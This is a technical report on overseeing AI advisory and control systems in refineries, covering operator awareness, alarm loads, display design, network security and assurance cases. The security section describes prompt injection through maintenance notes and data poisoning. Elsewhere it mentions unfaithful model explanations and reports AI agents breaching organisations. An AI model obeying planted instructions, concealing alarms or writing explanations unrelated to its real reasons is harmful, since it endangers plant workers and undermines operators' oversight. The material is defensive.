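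In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate and also has to watch the automation, which people do badly when it rarely fails. The operator also gets out of practice at running the plant by hand, but has to take over when the automation fails, usually while the plant is in an abnormal state. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training.

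Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) points out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the company can't reasonably expect the operator to judge whether each decision is right. The same problem applies to a forecast that spans three process units. Instead of asking the operator to redo the calculation, the company can ask for simpler checks, such as whether two pressure transmitters agree or whether a tank is filling as fast as the model predicts. These checks take a minute and require no optimisation.

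Operators lose skill slowly, and the loss is easy to miss. Amazu, Abbas and colleagues (2023) observe in *Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* that more automation leaves operators less involved in controlling the process by hand. An operator who used to handle twelve cooling upsets a year might handle one or two once the model prevents the rest. Fewer upsets are good for the plant, but they leave the operator with less practice for when the model is unavailable. New recruits may never learn to handle an upset at all.

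Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence supports. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems when no warning appears. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

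Operators may skip checks because they rarely find an error, not simply out of carelessness. If a model is right 98% of the time, an operator who checks every recommendation will make about 50 checks to find one error, often while other work is waiting. Telling operators to be vigilant won't change that ratio, but a site can make each check quicker and require checks only for advice that could do serious harm.

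### An experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 volunteers in the control room of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and analysed the results of 87. Most were chemical engineering master's students, and their average age was 25. The researchers split them into four groups. The first had no aid, the second had alarm prioritisation, the third had alarm prioritisation and procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had both of these and AI advice.

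*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that detected faults early and showed their likely consequences and a shortened set of steps. A probabilistic model built from the plant's physical equations chose the steps and a range for each setting. A reinforcement-learning model then proposed an exact value, which the software displayed only if it fell within the range.

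Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The third was a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. It set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, when a field operator was assumed to have fixed the fault.

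Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of the AI. In the two simpler faults, participants with AI advice reacted faster, recovered the plant faster and had fewer alarms. In the second fault, their outcomes were also safer. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that they acknowledged more alarms.

The AI did not significantly change the proportion of participants who failed to control the fault in any of the three scenarios. However, each group had only 21 people, so even a drop from eight failures to four would not have been significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI saved time, but only weak evidence on whether it prevented failures.

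Alarm prioritisation, which needs no AI, was associated with fewer failures during the flood (p = 0.034). That result is also fragile, because the comparison between the first two groups contains 31 statistical tests, and one or two of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

The results on awareness matter more for oversight. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 volunteers without the AI and 25 with it, and interrupted them during the task to ask about the state of the plant. The AI group scored significantly lower on monitoring and intervention, and slightly lower on planning. But in questionnaires after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. A site that relies on asking operators how aware they feel could therefore miss a loss of awareness.

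The evidence on workload is mixed. The paper's abstract claims that the AI reduced cognitive workload, but overall workload scores did not differ significantly, although participants with the AI were less frustrated. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later reported that participants with the AI had pupils 5% to 9% smaller during critical alarms, and interpreted this as a lower mental load. Smaller pupils could also mean that they were paying less attention. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant difference.

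Eye-tracking data are consistent with the awareness scores. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that participants with AI advice looked mainly at the suggestion and less at the written procedure. The advice panel may have encouraged this, since a box blinked whenever the suggestion changed. Some participants still checked the advice against the procedure before acting.

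Participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster, and those who strayed further from its suggested values took longer to recover the plant. But Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested values as optimal, so following the advice was almost the same as performing well. The experiment can't show whether anyone would have refused a bad recommendation, and the same fast, trusting response would be hazardous in a plant where the advice is sometimes wrong.

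These four papers use the same simulator and scenarios and seem to share many participants, so they count as one experiment. Their findings are also inconsistent. Abbas and colleagues' abstract mentions increased awareness, but their results describe it as lower. Abbas and colleagues also score overall performance as better without the AI, while Amazu and colleagues score it as better with the AI in both simpler faults. Abbas and colleagues averaged the three scenarios into one score per person, which may explain some of the difference.

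Students are also a poor substitute for operators with twenty years on the same unit, who might question the advice more, or less if they have grown used to it being right. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a study of power-grid operation, sought participants with substantial control-room expertise and used a realistic replica of a control room. A refinery could run a similar study with its own shift teams and training simulator, and include some wrong advice.

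Abbas and colleagues propose a further step, in which software predicts from the plant's logs whether the operator will cope. If it predicts that they won't, it suggests letting the software carry out the recovery. The operator would then have to decide whether to rely on automation when they are least able to judge it. The same prediction would be more useful for calling a second operator to the desk.

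### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, an explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously. The liquid outlet valve on the cracker's debutaniser was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column until it overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe broke. In the eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two seconds.

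The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several failings besides the false valve indication. The control-room displays gave no proper overview of the process, and too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An overview comparing the liquid entering and leaving each vessel could have exposed the shut valve. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that a site should limit its alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor, and should document the response to each one.

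A plant-wide model covering the cracker, the debutaniser and the flare could have helped here by replacing dozens of alarms with one message that liquid was entering the debutaniser and none was leaving. It would have needed a working flow meter at the outlet, because a model that relied on the valve's indicated position would have made the same error as the operators.

The same model could also have made things worse. Lightning had put several units into states that the model's training data might hardly include, so it could have produced many doubtful warnings on top of the 275 alarms. A written explanation that takes 20 seconds to read is little use when ten more alarms arrive in that time. Language models can also act unnecessarily, as they did in most of the episodes in Alhazmi's simulation that needed no action. And a model designed to protect production might keep recommending ways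 to run a unit that should be shut down.

During an alarm flood, the model should show one short summary and hold back its routine advice. The existing alarms should keep working as before, because the summary may be wrong.

### Twenty-nine false alerts a day

A model that monitors everything can by itself flood operators with false alerts, even if its error rate is low. Suppose it checks each of 20 units once a minute and gives a false alert in 0.1% of checks. It would make about 10.5 million checks a year and give about 10,500 false alerts, or 29 a day. If the site has 200 real events a year and the model detects all of them, only 1.9% of its alerts are real.

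The usual benchmarks are ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm management, and EEMUA 191, a British industry guide. Both treat about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, as an acceptable long-term average for one operator. Twice that is roughly the most an operator can manage. By this measure, 29 alerts a day looks modest.

But an operator who already gets 130 alarms a day would get 159 with the extra 29, which is above the acceptable level. The guidance also assumes that every alarm needs a response, and 98% of the extra ones don't. If each takes five minutes to investigate, the false alerts take up 2.4 hours a day.

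Alerts can also come in bursts that the daily average doesn't show. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. A faulty steam meter that feeds the model's forecasts for twelve units could cause twelve alerts in one minute on an otherwise quiet day.

Grouping alerts can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on why they are false.

| How the software groups alerts | False alerts a year | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
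|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 10,512 | 29 | 1.9% |
| One alert per fault, if each false alarm lasts ten minutes | 1,051 | 3 | 16% |
| One alert for the whole site in any ten minutes, if errors are independent | About 8,760 | 24 | At most 2.2% |

The second row covers the case where a drifting sensor makes the model repeat the same false alert for ten minutes, so one message can replace ten. In the third row, false alerts occur independently, and grouping removes only a sixth of them. About 33 of the 200 real events would also start within ten minutes of a false alert, and if they were grouped with it, the operator might never see them as separate problems. The software should therefore group alerts by a shared faulty input or physical cause, not just by arrival time, and should show a more serious alert separately even if it belongs to a group.

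Grouping doesn't replace a better detector. Without grouping, half the alerts would be real only if the model gave no more than 200 false alerts a year, or about one in every 53,000 checks.

### A screen that makes refusal possible

The screen below shows the debutaniser advice with illustrative numbers. In this example the advice is wrong because the pressure transmitter is drifting upwards.

| Part of the screen | What the operator sees |
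|---|---|
| Proposed change | Cut reboiler heat by 10%, from 8.0 to 7.2 megawatts. Uses data from 14:20. |
| Supporting measurements | Pressure is 10.6 bar and rising by 0.02 bar a minute, with the vent valve 80% open. |
| Conflicting evidence | The trip's own transmitter, which the model doesn't read, shows 9.9 bar and falling. The condenser's outlet temperature is normal. |
| Effects on other units | Gas compressor load rises from 91% to 94%. Butane in the gasoline rises from 1.0% to 1.6%, against a limit of 2.0%. |
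| Time remaining | Alarm at 10.8 bar in 10 minutes and limit of 11.0 bar in 20. The cut takes 5 minutes to work, so decide by 14:35. |
| Uncertainty | Peak pressure if the heat is cut now: 10.7 to 10.9 bar, if the reading is right. The training data has few hours like this one. |
| If nobody acts | If the reading is right, the pressure reaches 11.0 bar at 14:40. If it is wrong, the column doesn't need less heat. |
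| Choices | Accept, refuse, or ask the field operator to read the pressure gauge. |

The row for conflicting evidence is the most useful one for questioning the advice, so the model shouldn't generate it. When a model is wrong about the situation, it is likely to leave out the facts that contradict its advice. Engineers can instead choose a few independent measurements for each type of advice. The control system can display these every time, whether or not they conflict with the advice, because a blank row would look like agreement.

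The display should give the expected effect of doing nothing as much space as the effect of the recommended action, so that the operator has a baseline. Without it, a warning about rising pressure makes any action look better than waiting. Operators should also be able to ask for a check, so that when they are unsure they don't have to choose between following the advice and ignoring it. The "refuse" button should be as large and as quick to press as "accept".

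Eight rows are too many for an operator to read in two minutes, so for an urgent fault the screen should show only the change, the conflict and the deadline. Faults that leave operators less than ten minutes to respond still need an automatic action.

### Why a fluent explanation can mislead

In a product such as Orbital, one model makes the forecast and a language model writes the explanation. If the language model receives only the forecast and some documents, it has to write a plausible reason for a number it didn't calculate. It might attribute a predicted pressure rise to falling cooling-water flow when the forecast depended on the time of day.

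The same gap can appear when one language model produces both the answer and the explanation. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Newer models write better explanations, but that doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

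Engineers can test an explanation of the model's advice by changing the conditions it cites. If the explanation for reducing heat is that the cooling-water flow has fallen, they restore the flow in a simulator and run the model again. If the advice stays the same, the low flow wasn't necessary to it. Another cited condition might have been enough to produce the same advice, so the engineers should then remove all the cited conditions at once. If the advice still doesn't change, the explanation left out whatever produced it.

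Explanations can still be useful. Abbas and colleagues found that participants in the formaldehyde experiment who thought the AI was easier to understand also scored higher on awareness, although this may be because more attentive people understood it better. The best explanation for an operator is one they can check in a minute. An operator can disprove "Pressure 10.6 bar on the main transmitter at 14:20" more easily than a paragraph about condenser performance.

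### Training operators and measuring their oversight

Before the model goes live, a site should time its operators as they handle simulated upsets without it, then repeat the exercise every year with new upsets of similar difficulty. If operators have ten minutes to respond to a cooling failure, and diagnosing it took them six minutes at first but takes nine two years later, they have only one minute left to act. Some drills should take the model away halfway through an upset, because taking over from it is harder than working without it from the start. New operators should learn to run their units by hand before they see any recommendations.

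Operators also need practice refusing advice. In the simulator, instructors can mix wrong advice with sound advice. Some of the wrong advice should rest on a false reading, and some should help one unit but harm another. The model should also stay silent during a simulated fault, to test whether operators notice it without a prompt. Nobody should introduce wrong advice in the live plant.

A team's refusal rate alone gives little indication of how well it judges the advice. Suppose two teams each receive 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each team refuses 24. The first team refuses 16 of the wrong ones and eight of the sound ones. The second refuses at random, so it catches only about five of the wrong ones. A site should record the share of wrong advice each team refuses (80% for the first team) and the share of sound advice it refuses (10%). Refusing sound advice can also do harm,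 because it can let an upset grow.

A drill in which one recommendation in five is wrong also makes people more watchful, so some sessions should contain only one wrong recommendation, without warning. If the sessions are independent, 29 of them with no mistakes would put the upper limit on the failure rate just below 10%, by the earlier formula for failure-free trials.

In the live plant, engineers should review every refusal and a random sample of acceptances. If 2% of recommendations were wrong during shadow operation, operators who refused none of 500 live recommendations probably accepted about ten wrong ones.

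Much of this information is already in the control system's logs. Amazu and colleagues used such logs to measure reaction times, displays opened and alarms acknowledged, without eye trackers or sensors on the operators. They also note that plants rarely analyse their records of manual interventions. A site could measure how often operators open an independent reading before accepting advice, and how quickly they accept it. If most approvals come within five seconds, operators are probably not reading the screen. The site should use these figures to improve the screen and the training, not to reprimand operators, because operators who expect a reprimand will learn to open the independent reading without looking at it.

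None of this works if operators find it harder to refuse advice than to accept it. Managers make refusing harder when they ask for a written reason for every refusal but none for an acceptance, or set a target for the share of advice that operators follow. Tying the vendor's pay to savings can add to the pressure. The site should put in writing that an operator may refuse advice or shut down a unit without asking anyone, and that nobody will be penalized for a cautious decision that turns out to be unnecessary. Other shifts will notice whether managers keep that promise the first time an unnecessary shutdown loses a day's production.

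## Securing the model's connections to the plant

An operator who doubts the model's advice can check it against an instrument the model doesn't read. This check can also expose tampering, but only if the instrument's reading reaches the operator by a route an attacker doesn't control. A site therefore has to trace how data gets from the plant to the model and how advice or setpoints get back.

### From the transmitter to the model and back

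The debutaniser's pressure transmitter sends its signal to a controller on the control network. The controller adjusts the vent valve and passes the reading to the historian, and many sites keep a copy of the historian outside the control network. The model reads this copy, along with laboratory results and documents, on a server at the site or in its supplier's cloud. The model's advice appears on a screen. An operator then types the new setpoint into the control system, or a software connection sends it there.

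An attacker could interfere at any of these crossings, and a software fault could often have the same effect.

| Crossing | What could change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter to controller | The measurement or its scaling | The controller and the model both respond to a false pressure |
| Controller to historian | Stored values, timestamps or tag names | The controller works normally, but the model's picture of the plant is wrong |
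| Historian to the outside copy | Records go missing, arrive late or repeat | The advice fits an earlier state of the plant |
| Data and documents to the model | Training data, procedures or the model's version | Bad advice may continue after the tampering stops |
| Model to screen | The advice, its time or its stated uncertainty | The operator acts on advice the model never gave, or misses advice it did give |
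| Setpoint to controller | The value, or the controller that receives it | Equipment moves to a setpoint that nobody chose |

The comparison needed to detect an altered reading depends on where someone altered it. If someone alters a pressure reading between the controller and the historian, the control system's screen still shows the original value, which won't match the historian's. A change at the transmitter reaches both the screen and the historian, so only a separate instrument can expose it.

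Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, recommends sending a copy of the historian's data one way into a buffer network, where other systems can query it without reaching the control network. But Applied Computing's *What is Orbital* lists the DCS itself among Orbital's connections, and Kongsberg Digital's *Applied Computing* page advertises that Orbital "plugs directly into existing infrastructure". A buyer should ask whether Orbital can work from the copy alone, because a model that gives advice every few minutes has little need for a live connection to the controllers.

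### Why plant-wide access raises the stakes

Suppose each of ten units has its own software tool and account, and attackers have a 1% chance a year of stealing any given account. On average, they gain access to 0.1 units a year. If one plant-wide account with the same 1% chance replaces the ten, the average is still 0.1. But the chance that attackers gain access to all ten units in one year rises to 1%, from almost zero if thefts of the separate accounts are independent.

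Data from all ten units also reveals how a disturbance in one affects the others. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), warn that attackers could use centralised data to target their damage more precisely. (Operational technology means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.)

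The NCSC sensibly advises companies to centralise their connections, because one well-monitored entry point is easier to defend than ten improvised ones. A site can follow that advice without giving every user the same access. The model may have to read data from all ten units, but an engineer who supports the alkylation unit doesn't need an account that can change settings on the cracker.

An attacker who took over a supplier's update system could send an altered model to every refinery the supplier serves. A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it won't help if the attacker can sign with the supplier's key. Each site therefore has to test even signed updates before using them.

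NCSC recommends that suppliers providing remote support connect through an intermediary system in the buffer network, and only while they need access. If one supplier reports a break-in, the site can then cut off that supplier and leave the others connected.

### Three ways to return the advice

| Arrangement | Benefit | Remaining risk | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data export, with advice on a separate screen | An attacker who controls the model can't use the export link to send commands to the plant | People may act on false advice, and the exported data can leak | The model can't act, and operators have another screen to watch |
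| Operator entry of approved changes | A person and the control system's own limits both stand between the model and the valve | Habitual approval and typing errors | Frequent or closely timed changes become impractical |
| Restricted write connection | Fast, coordinated changes with a complete record | A permitted command can still be wrong, and attackers may target the checking software | The model can't make any change that the site hasn't allowed in advance |

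A data diode uses hardware to let data pass in only one direction. This blocks acknowledgements, so the sender can't tell whether a record has arrived, but numbering the records lets the receiving software detect gaps. The diode doesn't check whether the data is true. NCSC warns against using two diodes in opposite directions to recreate a two-way link in which software on the trusted side handles untrusted content.

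The separate screen matters here. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes demonstrations in which data left the control system through a diode and the results appeared both in an app and as guidance for the operator. Putting that guidance on the control system's own display requires a path back in, even if the path carries only text. CISA suggests that monitoring dashboards ideally appear in operators' existing displays, which is more convenient but gives up some of the protection of a separate screen.

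With operator entry, the model proposes exact values and the operator types in the ones they approve. This works well for a few changes a shift. If the model proposed ten setpoints every ten minutes, the operator would make up to 720 entries in a 12-hour shift. At one typing error per 500 entries, they would make one or two mistakes a shift, and the typing would leave little time to consider the advice.

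A restricted write connection puts checking software between the model and the controllers. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, has written a recommendation for this, NE 178. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a demonstration based on a draft of the recommendation. One server confirms the requester's identity and tests the request against the plant owner's rules. A second server translates the request into a change to a specific control variable, checks that the plant is ready for it, and confirms that the change is still needed and allowed. If a request contains several changes, the software makes all of them or none. It also logs each step.

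The demonstration used a water tank. The requester could only request that the inlet valve be opened or closed. The second server read the water level itself and would not close the valve if the level was below the midpoint of its range. The debutaniser's vent-valve rule is likewise independent of the model. But the demonstration simulated only one request on one tank, so it is limited evidence of how the design would perform in a refinery or against a determined attacker. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* reports that NAMUR has since published the recommendation.

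AI systems that can write to controls across a whole site are already in use. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025) describes closed-loop optimisation from Imubit across the Big West refinery in Utah, which processes 36,000 barrels a day. Imubit describes its controller as "securely integrated" into a plant's existing DCS or APC. A buyer should ask which setpoints the product can change and which device blocks changes to any others.

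The buyer should also ask which controllers the model writes to. A diagram in PTQ's *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025) lists both APC targets and PID setpoints as process control targets. If the model changes an APC target, the APC still applies its own limits. If the model writes directly to a PID controller, it bypasses those limits, and the site needs equivalent ones in the basic control system.

### The December 2025 guidance

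CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven partner agencies published their guidance on 3 December 2025, with contributions from BP and several security companies. It has four principles. The first is to understand AI, including its security risks and its effect on operators' skills. The second is to consider whether a particular use justifies the added risk, or whether an established tool would do. The third is to set up governance and testing, with named responsibilities. The fourth is to build oversight and fail-safe measures into the system.

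CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. NSA (2025), one of the partners, summarises this as pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate", so the advice allows other designs.

Their advice on suppliers is specific enough to copy into a contract. The supplier should list the AI features and software components in its product, state where the models run, and tell customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice. The site should control how the supplier uses the site's data, be able to switch AI features off, and ask whether the product works without a continuous connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud.

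The agencies hold people responsible for functional safety and recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. For advisory systems, they suggest passing recommendations through the site's existing change process. For systems that act, they suggest using thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In a refinery, this would rule out relying on a language model's opinion that a trip's transmitter is faulty.

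If the AI fails or its results fall below a set standard, the plant should return to ordinary automation or manual control. Staff should cover these failures in their safety procedures and incident plans.

The document states that its advice is voluntary and doesn't override existing law, so a site's legal duties on process safety stay the same. An inspector might still ask why a site disregarded advice from its own government's cyber agency.

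The guidance is less useful for a closed-loop plant-wide model than for simpler products. Its worked examples are about predictive maintenance, including a monitoring system with read-only access, and it mentions prompt injection and data poisoning only briefly.

### False readings and planted instructions

Accidental sensor errors usually leave inconsistencies that engineers can find, but an attacker can try to avoid leaving any. Someone who can alter several flow readings may be able to keep the mass balance intact, so a balance check protects less against tampering than against a single bad meter. A long run of successful tests is also weaker evidence of safety against an attacker, who will look for the case that fails.

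If the site retrains the model on altered readings, which is known as data poisoning, the model may keep giving bad advice after the live readings return to normal. Engineers should keep a protected copy of the training data so they can trace the change and retrain from an earlier point.

The documents a language model reads create a different weakness. The model receives the operator's question and the text of a work order as one stream of words, and it can't reliably separate information from instructions. In prompt injection, someone places text in a document that the model then treats as a command. For example, someone could write a maintenance note instructing the model to leave a certain alarm out of its summaries. Many more people, including contractors, can add text to a work order than can change a setpoint.

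The risk grows when one product reads both sensors and documents. An accurate high-pressure reading might appear beside a planted note attributing it to a faulty transmitter. The model could then dismiss the reading and cite the note as evidence, which would look to the operator like a careful diagnosis.

Filters can remove some planted instructions, but attackers can reword the instructions to get past them. A site can do more by limiting the model to approved documents, keeping contractors' text out until someone has reviewed it, and giving the language model no permission to change setpoints, alarms or limits. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, and in August OpenAI published a report on its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A site should therefore enforce restrictions on the model in the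 network and control system rather than rely on written instructions to the model.

### Minimum controls

| Control | What the site should confirm before use |
|---|---|
| Separate safety system | The model has no route to the safety instrumented system's logic, settings or bypasses, and the trips work with the model switched off |
| Least access | Each account can read or change only the tags it needs, and a firewall blocks write commands from advisory outputs |
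| Signed versions | The server rejects a model, rule file or update without a valid signature, and the site keeps the last tested version |
| Logged changes | The log distinguishes changes by the model, an operator and the supplier, and none of them can edit it |
| Tested disconnection | Shift staff can cut the model's connections at any hour and keep the plant running |
| Operation without the supplier's cloud | The plant runs normally with the link down, and the model either keeps working or visibly stops |

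A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shows why the safety system needs to be separate. Malware later named Triton reached the plant's safety controllers. The controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware.

Applied Computing says Orbital can run entirely on a customer's premises. A buyer can check this by unplugging the outside connection for several days and seeing whether the product still gives advice. The test should run past any online licence check, since a product that renews its licence every 30 days could pass a one-week test and stop working later.

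### Disconnecting the model

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes CISA's planning scenario, in which a company can't trust its internet connection or suppliers and attackers are already inside the control network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages critical infrastructure operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running.

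Detailed advice followed in July 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) recommends mapping every outside connection, removing dependencies that would prevent isolation, and cutting connections in stages, with a trigger for each stage. It often uses "must", but explains that this means best practice and refers readers to their own country's law for obligations.

A site could isolate a plant-wide model in stages, cutting the supplier's remote access first, then the write connection, then the data export. If a diode protects the export, NCSC says a site may be able to keep the export running while isolating everything else. The model could then continue to give advice, but operators shouldn't rely on that advice if attackers may have altered the data inside the plant.

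Cutting the model's write connection can leave its last setpoints in place, so the site needs to prepare for it. Suppose the model has raised the furnace outlet from 360 °C to 363 °C and would have lowered it again when the crude changed at midnight. If the site disconnects the model before then, the controller will stay at 363 °C after the change. The control system should therefore list every setpoint the model has moved, along with its usual value. Restoring them all at once could upset several units, so operators need a safe order and rate of change. The control system should also return to ordinary control automatically if the model's signal stops.

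The Australian Signals Directorate lists shared login, naming, backup and clock services among the less obvious dependencies that can cause trouble later. If the control network sets its clocks from an office server, they may drift during isolation, and the timestamps on readings from different units will then no longer match. The agency recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some can miss such dependencies. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan.

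Isolation has its own risks. Systems miss security updates, and staff may bring in malware on the USB drives they use to transfer files. If isolation lasts long, the model also goes without outside support while the plant changes. Operators should therefore practise running the plant without the model for longer than one shift. If they can't keep the plant safe without it, the model is a vital system, and the site must be able to run it and everything it depends on in isolation.

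## Approving, updating and withdrawing the model

If operators can run the plant without the model, the site can introduce it gradually and withdraw it when it goes wrong. Someone still has to decide at each step whether the evidence is good enough. An assurance case supports that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

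### An assurance case for one kind of advice

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) is a recommended practice for building such a case. DNV is a Norwegian company that assesses and certifies ships and industrial systems, so it has a commercial interest in assurance. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes the process in four steps. The team describes the system and states its claims, plans how to support them, gathers the evidence, and judges whether it justifies confidence. The team repeats these steps when the system or its surroundings change.

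The practice isn't specific to refineries. As Hafver (2025) explains in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, the requirements apply to the assurance process, so following them doesn't by itself show that a model performs well. In a report for Havtil, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, found no standard or guideline written specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry.

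Suppose the site wants the model to advise on the debutaniser's feed rate, and the column's design feed is 100 tonnes an hour. The top claim could be: "In steady production at 70% to 100% of design feed, shift operators can use version 3.2's advice on the debutaniser's feed rate without raising the risk of a butane release above the site's limit." Using version 3.3, or using the model during start-up, would need a separate case.

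| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The advice appears only within its scope | Tests of each way to leave the scope, such as a pump failure | The control system recognises steady production | It may not recognise slow changes |
| 2. Forecasts are accurate enough near the limits | Errors on a full year of later data and in shadow operation | Next year's feed and weather will be similar | Only 88 hours of data above 10.8 bar |
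| 3. A rule outside the model blocks the worst advice | Simulator runs in which the control system blocks a higher feed while the vent valve is more than half open | The valve's position signal is right | A false signal would defeat the rule |
| 4. The trip and relief valve protect the column if operators follow bad advice | Regular tests of both, and proof that the model has no route to the trip | Staff rarely bypass the trip | Human error could leave a bypass in place |
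| 5. Staff will notice if the advice gets worse | Monitoring results and a timed withdrawal drill | Engineers review the results every day | A fault can develop within hours |

The case should rely most on the fourth claim. Markussen and colleagues report a rule that analysts must assume a dangerous undetected fault more than once in ten years for control functions that don't meet a safety integrity level. The model advises rather than controls, but the same assumption seems wise. If the trip fails one time in 100 and the relief valve one time in ten, even one such fault in ten years gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.0001 releases a year. Years of good advice don't justify a lower figure, because software can run well until it receives a new combination of inputs.

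Engineers can test the argument by removing one claim at a time. If the top claim fails without claim 2, the site is relying on the model to be right. If the top claim still holds without claim 4, someone has probably given the model credit as a safeguard.

*A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) uses the term "assurance deficits" for gaps in knowledge like those in the last column of the table. A named person has to accept the risk these gaps leave. That person should be the operations manager, who can shut the column down and answers for its safety, rather than the project manager or the supplier. The signature should cover one version of the model and one scope, and expire after a year. If the evidence is too weak, *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) recommends more assurance work. The site can also narrow the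 claim, for example by capping the model's advice at 95% of design feed.

Managers can end up using an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed all 14 people aboard, found that the people involved in its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The site should therefore pay someone to argue against the top claim.

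### Four stages of introduction

The conditions below are a starting point, and each site has to set its own numbers.

| Stage | Before it starts | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | A frozen version has passed the offline and simulator tests | The trial has included hot weather and a fouled condenser. Engineers have judged 299 separate recommendations in a row, and none was hazardous |
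| Advice on one unit | The operations manager has signed the case. Operators have practised refusing bad advice and working without the model | Six months without a rise in time spent near limits. Operators still catch wrong advice in drills |
| Advice across units | Tests cover the links between units, and meters cover the steam, cooling water and flare | No unit or shared system has lost safety margin, in any regime within the scope |
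| Limited closed-loop mode | A new hazard review is complete. The control system enforces the limits and takes over if the model's signal stops | There is no further stage. The site reviews the authority every six months |

If the model doesn't meet the conditions for a stage, it stays there or goes back a stage. Good results at one stage aren't enough to justify moving to the next, because each stage introduces something the previous one didn't test.

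Shadow operation tests the model only under conditions that the operators chose. If they run the column at 85 to 92 tonnes an hour while the model keeps recommending 97, six months of accurate forecasts are weak evidence that it can predict how the column will behave at 97, where the condenser is closer to its limit. When operators first act on the model's advice, they should therefore change the feed in small steps, and engineers should compare the effect of each step with the forecast before allowing another.

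Using the model to advise on one unit doesn't test the connections between units. Three units have three possible pairwise connections, and ten units have 45.

Results from advisory mode reflect the operators' decisions as well as the model's recommendations. If 10 of 500 recommendations are wrong and operators reject eight of those ten, only two reach the plant. In closed-loop mode, all ten would reach it unless a fixed limit stopped them. Markussen and colleagues add that using AI for control or advice may require automatic protection where a site previously relied on a person to act.

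Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of DNV's practice, notes that giving AI more authority can reduce overall risk when the AI does a task better or faster than people. This might be true of small, closely timed changes to several setpoints. A site would need to show that this holds on its own plant, and can also choose to stay in advisory mode permanently.

### Changes that need a review

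US process safety rules exempt a "replacement in kind" from management of change. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, defines this as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Meeting the same accuracy target is a weak argument for treating a retrained model as a replacement in kind, because two models with the same average error can give opposite advice in the same situation. Reinstalling the same signed version on an identical server is much closer to a replacement in kind.

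| Change | What can go wrong | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Forecasts change for units nobody meant to alter | All regression tests, then shadow operation |
| New base model | The language model reads the same procedure differently or declines less often | Document questions and fault tests, with repeats |
| Prompts | A small change in wording alters the advice | The same tests as for a new base model |
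| Sensor mapping | The model reads the wrong instrument or the wrong units | Compare every changed tag with the control system's screen |
| Feedstock | The new feed falls outside the training data | Compare its properties with the approved range |
| Catalyst | The same settings give different products | Hide the affected advice until new tests pass |
| Equipment | Capacities, equations and drawings become outdated | Update them and repeat the affected tests |
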